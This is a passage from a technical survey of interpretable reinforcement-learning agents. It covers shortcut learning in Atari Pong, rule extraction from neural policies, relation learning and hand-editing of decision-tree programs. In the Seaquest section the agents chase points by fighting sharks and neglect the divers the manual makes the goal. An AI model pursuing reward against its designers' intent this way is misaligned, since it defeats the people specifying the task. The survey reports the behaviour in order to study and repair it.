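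NoEnemy hides only the opponent, which the repaired agent never sees in either game. The pruned object list Ω̄_t is therefore the same in both, and a policy that gets the same inputs chooses the same actions. Apart from chance, the agent's score on NoEnemy has to match its score on Pong, whether its policy is good, bad, or reliant on some other shortcut that nobody has noticed.

The test is useful only for checking the deletion. A drop in the score would have meant that the policy was still receiving some information about the opponent, perhaps through a relation that someone forgot to remove.

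LazyEnemy, where the opponent stands still after returning the ball, tests the repaired agent a little further. The opponent starts each chase from a different place than usual and may send back different shots, so an agent that had adapted too closely to the usual rallies could do worse. The opponent's paddle still couldn't mislead the agent, because the agent doesn't see it. The SCoBots experiments include LazyEnemy, but in describing the repair, Delfosse and colleagues mention the guided agent's results only on Pong and NoEnemy.

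The best evidence that the repair worked is the agent's score in ordinary Pong. With the opponent deleted from its inputs, the only moving things the agent can read are the ball and its own paddle. It can't return shots consistently from its own paddle's position alone, so an agent that averages 17.5 must be using the ball. The score doesn't show whether the agent would still play well if, say, the ball's speed changed. A demanding test of the repaired agent would have to alter something it still reads.

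### Pruning and rule extraction

The SCoBots scores don't show how pruning affects the readable policy. Grandien and colleagues reported some early evidence on this in October 2024. They trained agents on Pong and Boxing with and without pruning, then converted each network into a set of if-then rules with a method called ECLAIRE. To give ECLAIRE examples, they recorded 50,000 states while the network played, replacing a quarter of its moves with random ones to cover more situations. During play, the agent follows the rule with the highest confidence among those whose conditions hold.

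By "pruned" they mean that the agent received only the concepts that the SCoBots team had judged relevant to each game. In Pong this takes away the opponent along with the other items on the long list above, and in Boxing it takes away the information about motion. The experiment therefore tests the whole package, as the SCoBots comparison does. These are the average scores for networks with two hidden layers and for the rules extracted from them:

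| Policy and source of objects | Pong, unpruned | Pong, pruned | Boxing, unpruned | Boxing, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, true objects | 17.4 | 19.0 | 93.0 | 78.8 |
| Rules, true objects | 4.8 | 15.0 | 91.2 | 67.2 |
| Network, learned detection | 16.8 | 16.8 | 65.0 | 39.8 |
| Rules, learned detection | −7.6 | 14.4 | 51.8 | 37.8 |

In Pong, pruning had little effect on how well the network played, but it made the extracted rules a much better copy of the network. Converting the unpruned network into rules lowered the score by 12.6 points, compared with 4.0 for the pruned one. This may be because the network spreads its decisions over many overlapping concepts when it has them, so the extraction has to approximate a complicated function from a limited sample, and small mistakes can lose rallies. Unlike VIPER, this procedure doesn't collect more examples from states that the copy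 reaches through its own errors.

In Boxing, the pruned network scored 14 points lower than the unpruned one, and its rules scored further below the network they came from than the unpruned rules did. The rules' drop from 91.2 to 67.2 resembles the drop that Delfosse and colleagues found for guided agents, which is more reason to suspect the missing motion concepts.

The rows with learned detection show results from runs in which Grandien and colleagues also replaced OCAtari's nearly perfect object lists with a detector trained on the game's images. The detector learns to reconstruct each frame from separate objects and a background, using motion between frames to help locate the objects. A clustering step then sorts the objects into types, and a simple tracker matches them from one frame to the next. In Pong, the detector often missed the ball. The two-layer network still scored 16.8 with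 both the full and pruned lists, even though the opponent's paddle could have provided a second cue to the ball's position. Networks with a single hidden layer scored 5.4 with the full list and −1.0 with the pruned one, so a weaker learner may have had some use for the extra cue.

These results should carry little weight. The team trained each configuration only once, for 10 million frames, and the published spreads cover just five test episodes of that run, so they don't show how much a second run would differ. Even within one run, the two-layer rules in unpruned Pong had a spread of 5.7 points. The team did not test the pruned agents on NoEnemy or LazyEnemy, so the results cover performance but not reliance on shortcuts. The rules were also not very readable. Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that there were very many, with long conditions, and that several rules recommending different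 actions could apply at once.

### Image classifiers that find the shortcut again

Researchers have studied the effects of deletion more directly in image classifiers. In *Debugging Concept Bottlenecks Through Intervention*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) argue that removing concepts from a trained model is insufficient when the part that extracts the concepts is incomplete or entangled. It is incomplete if the remaining concepts don't cover what the task requires, and entangled if a remaining concept also carries information about a deleted one.

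Their fuller study, *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), measures the problem. In Waterbirds, one of its image collections, a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most of the waterbirds appear in front of water and most of the landbirds in front of land, so the background is an easy shortcut. A second collection, MetaShift, also has a known shortcut. The important figure is worst-group accuracy, which for Waterbirds is the model's lowest accuracy on any combination of bird and background. Six people reviewed the concepts of two kinds of model and deleted those that seemed irrelevant to the task. The researchers then compared four versions of each model, including one treated with their own method, CBDebug.

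| Model and images | Original | Deletion only | Deletion and ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

Deletion alone helped PIP-Net slightly but hurt the Post-hoc CBM badly. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the number of concepts explains the difference. PIP-Net learns between 100 and 200, so it can still use others after some are deleted, while the Post-hoc CBM has only about 10 to 30 and had relied on the background rather than the useful ones. The unguided Pong agent's collapse on NoEnemy looks like a more extreme case of the same problem.

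Ordinary retraining was meant to fix this but mostly didn't. The original Post-hoc CBM had used "beach", "harbor" and "lake" to recognise waterbirds, and "forest" and "tree" to recognise landbirds. People deleted such concepts, and the researchers retrained the model on the same images. Because the backgrounds still predicted the answer, the retrained model learned to use other background concepts, "water" for waterbirds and "bamboo" for landbirds.

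CBDebug uses the deleted concepts to correct the training data. It first records how strongly each deleted concept responds to every training image. It then makes a second copy of these records with the class labels shuffled, which breaks any link between background and bird, and trains a small classifier to tell the shuffled records from the real ones. If η is the probability that the classifier gives to "shuffled" for a particular image, that image gets the weight

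u = η / (1 − η)

Suppose half the birds are waterbirds, half the backgrounds are water, and bird and background match in 95% of the images. Waterbirds on water make up 47.5% of the real records but only 25% of the shuffled ones, so an ideal classifier gives them a weight of 25 / 47.5, or about 0.5. Waterbirds on land make up 2.5% of the real records and 25% of the shuffled ones, so they get a weight of 10. With these weights, the background no longer predicts the bird. CBDebug also pastes or blends images of the deleted concepts into some of the low-weight pictures without changing the label. For example, it might add bamboo to a picture of a waterbird on water.

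The method gave the best worst-group accuracy of the four in every row, but the gains vary in size and reliability. On Waterbirds with the Post-hoc CBM, the spread across sessions was 16 points, and reweighting without the added images did slightly better, at 55.6%. The method can also lower average accuracy. When a language model chose the deletions for CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. Enouen and Galhotra also warn that poor deletion choices can undo the benefit.

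A SCoBot uses fixed formulas to compute relations from a list of objects, so its concepts can't become entangled during training the way learned concepts can. They can still overlap, as the distances and midpoints in Pong do, but a person can trace the overlap by reading the formulas. This is an advantage over image models, where people may discover only after retraining that "bamboo" stands for "land".

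Retraining a Pong agent in ordinary Pong puts it back in a game where the opponent still follows the ball, so any concept that reveals the opponent's position will be as useful as before. Reweighting the data would be awkward because the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball are so closely correlated that few frames show them far apart, and those few would need enormous weights. The weights would also need constant revision, since the agent produces new data as it learns. It is simpler to train the agent on LazyEnemy, where the opponent's paddle is uninformative in every rally, even if it remains among the agent's inputs.

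However, better data won't help an agent if its list of concepts lacks a quantity that the intended play depends on, as the Boxing list did once motion was removed. In that case, someone has to add the missing quantity to the list.

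## Adding relations so the policy can express the intended cue

After a designer removes the opponent from a Pong agent's inputs, a neural network can still learn the rule "move up when the ball is above the paddle" from their heights. A decision tree that tests one feature at a time may have no useful feature to test unless it also receives the difference between the two heights.

### Why single-feature tests build a staircase

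Each state of the game can be plotted as a point on a graph, with the paddle's height on the horizontal axis and the ball's height on the vertical axis. The boundary between "move up" and "move down" is the diagonal where the two heights are equal. A test such as "is the ball higher than 50?" can only split the graph along a horizontal or vertical line, so a tree of such tests divides it into rectangles and approximates the diagonal in steps.

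As an illustration, suppose both heights run from 0 to 100 and every combination is equally likely. With one test, the best a tree can do is ask whether the ball is above 50, which gives the wrong move in 25% of states. With three tests, it can ask whether the paddle is below 50 and then compare the ball with 25 or with 75. If the paddle is at 40 and the ball at 30, this tree moves the paddle up, because 30 is more than 25, although the ball is below it. The tree is wrong in 12.5% of states. In general, the best tree with n single-feature tests is wrong in a share

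1 / (2(n + 1))

of states, so it needs 49 tests to get the error down to 1%. A single test of whether ball height minus paddle height is above zero gets every state right.

The mistakes happen when the ball and paddle are nearly level, which is when an agent needs precision to hit the ball with the edge of its paddle. If both heights vary over the 156 pixels the ball can cover, a staircase of 31 tests still gets some gaps of almost 5 pixels wrong.

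The shortcut needs the same kind of test, because comparing the agent's paddle with the opponent's also requires a diagonal boundary. Leaving out relations therefore hinders the shortcut and the intended rule about equally.

### What happens without relations

Delfosse and colleagues measured how much SCoBots depend on relations by removing the relation layer, which left the agents with only properties such as positions. The neural agents did significantly worse in only one of nine games, Seaquest, while the decision-tree agents did worse in six. Delfosse and colleagues attribute the gap to the network's ability to recompute relations internally. A designer who checks only the network after a deletion could therefore miss damage to the tree.

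The Seaquest result is puzzling because the guided Seaquest agent also received no relations, yet it scored more than twice as high as the unguided one. The two results are consistent only if the ablation started from a different set of concepts. Removing the relation layer also changes the network that the tree imitates, so some of the trees' losses may come from imitating a weaker network.

An experiment by Kohler and colleagues avoids this problem by keeping the oracle and changing only the tree. Their system, INTERPRETER, records the oracle's play as a table with one row per state and one column per feature. It then adds a column for the difference between each pair of features and runs CART, a standard algorithm that builds a tree by repeatedly choosing the test that best separates the oracle's actions. Because the features include positions from the previous frame, the differences capture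 speeds as well as distances.

When Kohler and colleagues left out the difference columns, no tree came close to its oracle on the Atari games, even with many nodes. With the columns, 16-node trees beat their oracles on Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders, and 64-node trees matched or beat theirs on six of eight games. Tennis remained too difficult for a single 64-node tree.

A long staircase may still play well, but a person would struggle to find a shortcut in it. Bastani and colleagues' tree got a perfect Pong score using single-feature tests, but it had 769 nodes and played a different implementation of the game. INTERPRETER's printed Pong program scores 15.5 with seven comparisons.

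Pairwise differences also have limits. They can't predict where the ball will reach the paddle's side of the screen, because that requires multiplying the ball's vertical speed by its remaining travel time. SCoBots include a relation that projects one object onto another's path, which comes closer to this prediction.

### The cost of adding every difference

A state with n features has n(n − 1)/2 distinct pairwise differences, so doubling the features roughly quadruples the differences. Seaquest has 172 features, which give 14,706 differences. INTERPRETER collects 10,000 states in each of ten rounds, so the final table has 100,000 rows. At four bytes per number, the Seaquest differences alone would take up about 5.9 gigabytes. Kohler and colleagues ran out of memory in games of this size, including Kangaroo and Space Invaders, and recorded those failures as random scores.

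Masking solved the problem by dropping features that never change. In Pong, the two paddles never move sideways, so their horizontal positions can be dropped. Masking reduced Seaquest's features from 172 to 54, which leaves 1,431 differences and a table about a tenth the size. Average scores rose substantially, although part of that gain reflects runs that no longer crashed.

Dropping a constant feature loses nothing in the original game, because the tree can include its value in a threshold. If a ladder always stands at 132, "the player is at most 3 pixels to the right of the ladder" means the same as "the player's position is at most 135". But the second test only works while the ladder stays there. INTERPRETER masks Kangaroo's ladders, and JAXtari lets researchers move them. An agent using the masked tree would walk to the old position, so masking can replace an intended cue with a memorised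 location. A designer who expects the layout to change should keep such features even though they are constant in training.

Another way to save memory would be to subtract only quantities of the same kind, such as heights from heights. If half of Seaquest's 54 remaining features were vertical and half horizontal, this would leave 702 differences. It would also remove many comparisons that have no clear meaning.

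### New relations can become new shortcuts

The Pong shortcut was itself a relation, and the unguided SCoBot that used it also had the vertical distance to the ball among its concepts. Adding the intended relation makes the intended policy possible, but doesn't ensure that training produces it. If a tree is distilled from an oracle that follows the opponent, adding relations may only help the tree copy the shortcut more exactly.

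A large set of automatic differences also gives the tree many accidental patterns to fit. For example, INTERPRETER's Seaquest program subtracts a submarine's previous horizontal position from a shark's height. Such a test may separate the oracle's actions well in the recorded states, but there is no obvious reason it would keep working if the submarines arrived from somewhere else.

The clearest example comes from a maize-farming simulator, where Kohler and colleagues used INTERPRETER to copy a human expert's fertilising policy. The expert applied fertiliser 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The program chose exactly the same actions, but its first test subtracts the number of days since sowing from a nitrogen measurement. The expert seems to go by the date, but the program mixes it with a quantity in different units and might fertilise on the wrong day if nitrogen followed an unusual course.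 An agricultural specialist confirmed that the features the program relied on most were sensible, though this does not show that the program combines them sensibly.

Anyone who adds relations to repair a shortcut therefore needs to inspect the new policy as carefully as the old one. In Pong, removing the opponent first would also be safer, because the automatic differences then couldn't include its height.

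### Relations written by people or invented from recorded play

The simplest way to add a relation is for a person to write a function for it. Delfosse and colleagues designed SCoBots so that users can add functions to the original list. However, the network takes a fixed number of inputs, so adding a function in practice means retraining the network and fitting a new tree. The person also has to know which relation is missing.

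*EXPIL* (Sha, Shindo and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to find relations automatically. It starts with recordings of a teacher, such as a trained neural agent, and two general measurements, the distance and the direction between two objects. It divides each measurement into narrow ranges and treats each range as a candidate predicate, such as "the enemy is between 4% and 5% of the maximum distance away". In GetOut, the game with a key, a door and an enemy, this produced more than 800 candidates.

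EXPIL gives each candidate two scores for each action:

- Necessity is the average truth of the predicate in states where the teacher took the action.
- Sufficiency is the average falsity of the predicate in states where the teacher did something else.

A predicate that is always true has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0. Narrow ranges usually have low necessity because they are rarely true. EXPIL therefore joins several ranges of the same measurement and drops the least helpful ones until sufficiency reaches a set threshold. One predicate it invented for GetOut is true when the enemy is between 4% and 8% of the maximum distance away, which Sha and colleagues interpret as a safe distance for jumping. EXPIL builds rules from these predicates and learns the rules' weights from reward.

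Sha and colleagues compared EXPIL with PPO and with NUDGE, the logic-rule system, after removing NUDGE's task-specific predicates. In Loot, the agent matches keys to locks, and in Threefish, it eats smaller fish and avoids a larger one.

| Game | Random | Human | PPO | NUDGE | EXPIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GetOut | −22.5 | 13.5 | 3.8 | −26.1 | 13.7 |
| Loot | 0.6 | 5.7 | 4.5 | −0.2 | 4.3 |
| Threefish | −0.7 | 2.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.4 |

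Without suitable predicates, NUDGE did no better than random play in GetOut and Loot. With its invented predicates, EXPIL matched the human score in GetOut, but scored slightly below PPO in Loot and far below people in Threefish.

Both scores measure agreement with the teacher, which is a problem for repairing shortcuts. If the teacher in Pong moved up whenever the opponent was above its paddle, "the opponent is above the paddle" would score at least as well as "the ball is above the paddle", and EXPIL could well select the shortcut. One of EXPIL's GetOut rules for jumping over the enemy also requires the door to lie within a four-degree range of directions. The door has no obvious bearing on whether a jump will clear an enemy, so this condition may reflect where the teacher tended to be when it jumped.

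### Learning what a relation means with a language model's help

GRAIL, the 2026 system by Shindo and colleagues, starts with named relations and learns when each should count as true. The right definition depends on the game. In Kangaroo, being "left of the ladder" is useful only if the player is on the same platform as the ladder. In Skiing, the player has to steer before reaching a flag, so "left of the flag" should apply while the flag is still some way down the slope.

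GRAIL builds on BlendRL, which combines logic rules with a neural policy and normally relies on experts to define the relations. In GRAIL, a language model, either GPT-4o or Claude 4 Sonnet, writes the rules and gives a rough definition of each relation in a short Python function. GRAIL then trains a small neural network for each relation. The network takes the horizontal and vertical offsets between two objects, divided by the screen's width and height, and returns a truth value from 0 to 1.

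The networks learn from reward and from the language model's rough definitions at the same time:

total loss = BlendRL loss + (1 − γ · t/T) · c · alignment loss

The BlendRL loss falls as the policy earns more reward. The alignment loss compares each network with its rough definition at 2,401 offsets spread evenly across the possible range. If the definition gives 1 and the network gives 0.2, the penalty at that offset is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. If the network gives 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1. The constant c sets the strength of this guidance, and t is the current training step out of T. With γ set to 1, the guidance falls to zero by the end of training, so reward ultimately determines what each relation means.

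Training has two stages, because GRAIL can't tell which rules are useful before their relations mean something, and the relations receive feedback only through the rules. In the first stage, the team removed all enemies, switched off the neural policy, kept the rule weights fixed and rewarded only major achievements, such as reaching the joey. In the second, they froze the learned relations and trained a new neural policy in the full game. These are the average scores from the first stage:

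| Policy | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural PPO | 1,045 ± 577 | 453 ± 93 | −5,492 ± 2,496 |
| BlendRL, expert definitions | 3,683 ± 29 | 983 ± 93 | none reported |
| BlendRL, GPT-4o's definitions unchanged | 1,112 ± 40 | 783 ± 63 | −5,171 ± 124 |
| BlendRL, Claude's definitions unchanged | 910 ± 63 | 559 ± 46 | −5,388 ± 60 |
| Learned definitions, no alignment loss | 1,280 ± 372 | 953 ± 14 | −5,086 ± 128 |
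| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 3,540 ± 131 | 874 ± 40 | −5,253 ± 95 |
| GRAIL with Claude | 3,625 ± 36 | 981 ± 162 | −5,021 ± 22 |

With Claude, GRAIL came within 2% of the expert definitions in Kangaroo and Seaquest. The language models' original definitions did much worse in both games, so adjusting them through play was essential. The alignment loss helped less consistently. It nearly tripled the score in Kangaroo, but in Seaquest and Skiing, learning from reward alone did about as well as GRAIL with Claude and better than GRAIL with GPT-4o. The alignment loss may still help keep "left" from coming to mean "right", which scores don't measure.

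Shindo and colleagues average each result over three training runs and report the best of several values of c. They took the expert scores from the original BlendRL paper instead of rerunning those agents, so small differences from the expert definitions mean little.

Results in the full games were more mixed. In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude scored 8,155 points, against 5,925 for BlendRL with expert definitions and 2,589 for the neural agent. But it reached the joey only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 for the expert version. In Seaquest, BlendRL scored 4,706 points but never rescued all the divers. GRAIL with GPT-4o did so about once per episode but scored only 334, less than the neural agent's 2,216. Better definitions did not resolve the conflict between scoring points and achieving the intended goal, because that conflict comes from a fault in the reward.

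GRAIL can also learn relations that don't match their names, which is hard to notice from the rules. In some Kangaroo runs, "left of the ladder" became true near a ladder on a different platform, and "on the ladder" was biased towards the top platform, probably because reaching the top earns so much reward. Shindo and colleagues found that this usually happened when c was too low. The rule "climb if on the ladder" would still look correct, so a reader would have to inspect a map of the relation's truth values across the screen. This is practical here because each network has only two inputs.

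In *Review of "GRAIL"*, published by *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence*, an anonymous reviewer argues that the system adjusts relations whose identities the language model has already fixed, rather than discovering their meaning independently. The objection is fair, since the rules give "left of the ladder" its role before training begins. The reviewer suggests swapping or corrupting some of the rough definitions to see how much GRAIL depends on them. That dependence could be useful for a repair, because a person who knows the intended relation could supply the rough definition. But GRAIL can't add a relation that neither the person nor the language model has named.

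### No published test as a repair

None of these teams added a relation to fix a shortcut they had found. SCoBots had relations from the start, INTERPRETER's differences were meant to help small trees match their oracles, and EXPIL was meant to reduce hand-written knowledge. Shindo and colleagues mention the Pong shortcut as motivation for GRAIL but don't test GRAIL on Pong.

A direct test of adding relations would start with a Pong tree that has only plain heights and remove the opponent's height. Researchers would then use the same retrained oracle to fit two trees, one with the height difference between ball and paddle and one without it, and compare their scores on ordinary Pong and on versions with a changed ball speed. The ablations suggest that the difference would help a small tree considerably. Adding it would not have repaired INTERPRETER's Pong program, which already used it but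 still read the opponent's height until Kohler and colleagues edited the program by hand.

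## Editing a decision-tree program by hand

Kohler and colleagues removed the opponent from their Pong program by replacing one variable in one line. They made the change after training, without retraining the oracle or the tree. This was possible because INTERPRETER outputs ordinary Python, which a person can change in a text editor and rerun immediately.

### From an oracle to a short program

INTERPRETER gathers its data with the DAgger loop, in which the oracle plays the first round and then labels the states that each new tree reaches. Every tree has a limit on the number of leaves, the end points that specify an action. A tree with K leaves has K − 1 tests, so a tree limited to eight leaves has at most seven comparisons to read.

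After ten rounds, INTERPRETER tests all ten trees on the training game and keeps the one with the best score. A tree that relies on a shortcut does well in that game. A designer who suspected a shortcut could also compare the ten trees on LazyEnemy with little extra work, though Kohler and colleagues don't report trying this.

The last step turns each test into an if-else statement and each leaf into a returned action. This involves no learning or randomness, so the program returns the same action as the tree in every state. INTERPRETER then merges branches that lead to the same action, which shortens the program without changing its behaviour.

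### One variable in the Pong program

Here is the whole Pong program, which scores 15.5, in simplified notation. Height values increase down the screen, so a smaller value means a higher position.

```
1   if player_y - ball_y <= -0.59:
2       if ball_x <= -0.61: move = UP
3       elif player_y - ball_y <= -0.81: move = DOWN
4       else: move = STAY
5   elif ball_x <= 0.05:
6       if enemy_y <= 0.25: move = DOWN
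7       else: move = UP
8   elif ball_x - ball_y > -0.20 and player_y - ball_y > -0.43:
9       move = UP
10  else: move = STAY
```

Lines 1 to 4 apply when the agent's paddle is well above the ball. If the ball is far into the opponent's side, the paddle moves up. Otherwise, it moves down if the gap is large and stays still if the gap is moderate. Lines 8 to 10 apply when the ball is on the agent's side and the paddle is not well above it. They move the paddle up if it is too low and the ball passes a test based on its horizontal position minus its height. That test has no obvious meaning, but the rest of these lines do what a designer would want.

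The shortcut is in line 6, one of the program's six if-tests. The program reaches this line only when the ball is on the opponent's side and the paddle is level with the ball, below it or slightly above it. The move then depends only on the opponent's vertical position. Someone had to read the code to find this problem. A ranking of features by importance would have been little help, because the one Kohler and colleagues computed for Pong puts the vertical distance between paddle and ball first.

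The edit changes line 6 to

```
6       if ball_y <= 0.25: move = DOWN
```

To see the effect, suppose the opponent has just returned the ball from near the top of the screen and the ball has dropped quickly. The agent's paddle is at 0.40, the ball's height is 0.50 and its horizontal position is −0.30. On line 1, the difference is −0.10, which is greater than −0.59, so the program skips to line 5. The ball is to the left of 0.05, so the program goes on to line 6.

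| Game | Opponent's height | Ball's height | Original program | Edited program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Pong | 0.48 | 0.50 | Up | Up |
| LazyEnemy | −0.50 | 0.50 | Down | Up |

In ordinary Pong, the opponent has followed the ball down, so both programs make the same move. In LazyEnemy, the opponent is still near the top where it struck the ball, and the original program moves the paddle the wrong way, assuming its move in ordinary Pong is right. The error can last only until the ball crosses to the agent's side, where the program stops using the opponent's position.

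The original line 6 moves the paddle down when the opponent is high and up when the opponent is low. The edited line keeps this strategy but uses the ball as its cue, so the paddle still doesn't follow the ball. It moves down when the ball is high and up when the ball is low. This could be a sensible way to prepare for a return, because a ball hit steeply from the top of the screen tends to arrive near the bottom.

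Kohler and colleagues report that the edited program played about as well as the original on ordinary Pong and avoided the original's drop in performance on LazyEnemy. The result on ordinary Pong is more informative, because once the program no longer mentions the opponent, a motionless opponent can affect it only by sending back different shots. Searching its text for "enemy" is enough to confirm that the shortcut is gone, a much simpler check than any available for a neural network.

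### Why the old threshold still worked

The number 0.25 on line 6 was fitted to the opponent's height, and nobody adjusted it for the ball's height. It still worked because the two heights are nearly interchangeable in ordinary play. Kohler and colleagues report a 99.9% correlation between them, slightly above the 99.6% in the SCoBots experiments.

Suppose the rescaling gives each height an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For two such quantities with correlation r,

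average squared difference = 2(1 − r)

With r = 0.999, the mean squared difference between the ball's and the opponent's heights is 0.002, so the heights typically differ by about 0.045. With r = 0.996, they differ by about 0.09. The swap changes the program's move only when the two heights fall on opposite sides of 0.25. With differences this small, that happens in roughly 1 to 3% of states.

High correlation alone would not have been enough, because two quantities can rise and fall together and still have different values. If the program used raw pixels measured from the top edge of each object, a 16-pixel paddle centred on a 4-pixel ball would have a height 6 pixels smaller than the ball's. A threshold of 100 for the paddle would then correspond to 106 for the ball. More generally, if the intended cue is approximately a + b × shortcut, the test "shortcut ≤ c" should become

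intended cue ≤ a + b × c

when b is positive. When b is negative, the inequality also has to change direction. A designer can estimate a and b from recorded play before making the swap.

The swap is also risky if the two cues disagree in the states that reach the edited line, even if they agree elsewhere. In Pong, the opponent falls furthest behind the ball on steep shots, which are the ones that win points. Retuning the threshold on the edited program would help with such errors. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) describes a similar method for control programs. A language model changes the program's structure, and a numerical search then adjusts its constants, because guessing good values by editing the code is inefficient.

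### Seaquest and a rule that ignores the reward

In Seaquest, the player's submarine shoots enemies, picks up divers and must surface for oxygen. The manual makes rescuing divers the goal, but Kohler and colleagues found that both the oracle and its tree fought sharks and did not bring the divers they collected to the surface. They attribute this to the game's rewards, which come from killing enemies. They repaired a 32-node program by adding a rule at the top:

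```
if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"
```

The original program saved at least one diver in 18.6% of cases, and the edited one did so in 98.5%.

The fault here is in the reward, and deleting a concept would not have corrected it. The edit could work because it bypasses training. Whoever writes the rule decides what the agent does when the condition holds, whether or not that earns points. Further training on the game's own reward would therefore tend to undo the repair.

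Kohler and colleagues don't define diver_0, so it is unclear what the condition detects. Their purpose and the result suggest that diver_0 is a diver already on board, with a coordinate of zero when there is none. But the object list that Delfosse and colleagues give for Seaquest has separate entries for the divers and the count of collected divers, so the name could equally refer to a diver still in the water. The submarine would then rise whenever a diver appeared, whether or not it had picked one up. A third possibility is that diver_0 is rescaled, like the other positions in the program, in which case the condition is true only when the diver is towards the right of the screen. If the names in a readable program are ambiguous, a person can follow its logic and still not know what it does.

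Saving at least one diver is also a modest target. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation for the game, a player who has to surface with fewer than six divers loses one of them. A submarine that rises as soon as it has one diver therefore loses a diver each time and never collects all six. A rule closer to the manual's goal would send the submarine up when it holds six divers or is short of oxygen. OCAtari lists both the diver count and the oxygen bar, so the designer could write such a rule, though the agent would also need rules for reaching the divers.

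The paper's text does not report a total score for the edited program. The edit may have lowered the score, because the new rule comes first and overrides everything below it. While the rule's condition holds, the submarine neither shoots nor dodges, and it may reach the surface in situations that were rare when the rest of the tree was trained. A large drop would not be surprising, since the GRAIL agents that learned to rescue all the divers scored far fewer points than agents that didn't. A designer might accept that loss, but would need to know its size.

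### Tennis: two small programs in place of a large one

The third edit improves play in Tennis rather than removing a shortcut. Tennis resembles Pong, except that the players also move up and down the court and play from both ends. No single program of 16 to 64 nodes matched the oracle. Kohler and colleagues split the game by the player's position and distilled a 32-node program for each end. They joined the two with a test of whether the player's height minus the opponent's is above zero. The joined program did better than single programs of 32 or 64 nodes.

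This is surprising at first, because INTERPRETER could have put the same test at the top of a 64-node tree. The likely reason is that CART chooses tests one at a time and never looks ahead, a limitation that Kohler and colleagues acknowledge. It prefers the test that leaves the most uniform groups of actions, usually according to the Gini impurity,

1 − Σ p_k²

where p_k is the share of states in the group with action k. A group with only one action has an impurity of 0, and a group split evenly between two actions has an impurity of 0.5.

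Suppose a player should back away from deep shots and step forward for short ones. At the top of the court, backing away means moving up the screen, and at the bottom it means moving down. If all four combinations of end and shot are equally common, half the correct moves at each end are up and half are down. Splitting the states by end therefore leaves the impurity at 0.5, so the split has no benefit by CART's criterion. Splitting by depth of shot doesn't help either, even though the two tests together determine every move. A person who understands the game knows that the end matters and can add that test by hand.

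The two programs may also have done better because each had its own training data. Either way, the edit fixed a lack of skill. Both programs still copy the oracle, so any shortcut the oracle uses in Tennis could remain in them.

### Editing compared with retraining

Editing a program by hand is far quicker than retraining an agent. Kohler and colleagues trained each Atari oracle for 20 million steps on a computing cluster, and repairing the SCoBots agent for Pong took another training run of similar length. INTERPRETER extracts a program in a few minutes on a laptop processor, and changing a line takes seconds. An edit is also precise, because the program chooses the same move as before in every state where the changed line doesn't run.

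The drawback of such a precise edit is that the rest of the program can't adapt to it. In Pong, the remaining thresholds still suit an agent that watched the opponent. An agent retrained without the opponent could find a different way to wait for the ball, but the edited program keeps the old one. This did little harm in Pong because the two cues nearly always lead to the same move. The Seaquest rule changes where the submarine spends its time, so the old branches are more likely to work poorly there.

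Some policies also contain too little of the intended behaviour for an edit to redirect. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) presents SYMPOL, a method that trains a decision tree from reward without an oracle. In one test, the agent had to get past lava to a goal, and both were always in the same places. The agent solved the task, but it had only learned to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty square on its left, in effect following the wall. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. After they retrained it with random positions, the new tree recognised the goal and solved the altered layouts. Replacing one cue with another in the old tree would not have achieved this, because the tree had no strategy for finding the goal and someone would have had to write one.

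Editing a program also leaves its oracle unchanged, which becomes a problem if the designer later runs INTERPRETER again to get a larger tree. Even if the edited program plays in the first round, the oracle still supplies the answer treated as correct for every state the program visits. If the oracle relies on the opponent, its labels will too, and the new tree may test the opponent's height again. In Seaquest, a tree trained on an oracle that ignores divers would never learn to surface with one.

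The designer can make the same edit to each new program, or retrain the oracle with the opponent deleted. The designer could also use the edited program as the oracle, since it outputs an action for any state. INTERPRETER doesn't need a neural oracle, as its copy of the human fertilising policy showed. Using the edited program would preserve the edit, but the new tree could hardly play better than the program it imitates.

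### Why large trees are hard to edit

The Pong program has few enough tests that a person can trace every route to line 6. In a tree with hundreds of tests, the same cue may appear in many places and have a different role in each. The effect of an edit also depends on its position in the tree. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* points out that a change near the top can send states down entirely different paths. A change just above a leaf affects only the states that reach that point.

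In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) shrink large trees through a series of tested edits. They use the method from INTERPRETER to distil trees of up to 1,024 leaves for simulated control tasks. Their main algorithm runs the tree, counts the visits to each node, and removes a batch of the least visited ones. It then runs the smaller tree and accepts the change only if the reward stays high enough. Otherwise, it splits the batch in half and tries each half separately, until it finds the nodes whose removal lowers the reward too much.

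The designer sets two limits on how much the score can drop, one for each step and one for the total loss. Suppose the original tree scores 200, and the designer allows a loss of 5% per step and 20% overall. If the last accepted tree scored 192, the next must score at least 182.4, and no accepted tree can score below 160. The required score never exceeds 190, even if a tree scores 230 by luck.

The reward check is necessary because some rarely visited nodes are crucial. Scores also change unevenly with tree size. In a lunar landing task, the tree with 1,024 leaves scored 236.5, one with 116 leaves scored 137.9, and one with 32 leaves scored 206.4. These averages each have a spread of about 90 to 165 points. If that is the variation between episodes, a designer would need roughly 800 episodes per tree to detect a 10-point drop reliably, so testing every edit to a large tree would soon require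 a very large number of episodes.

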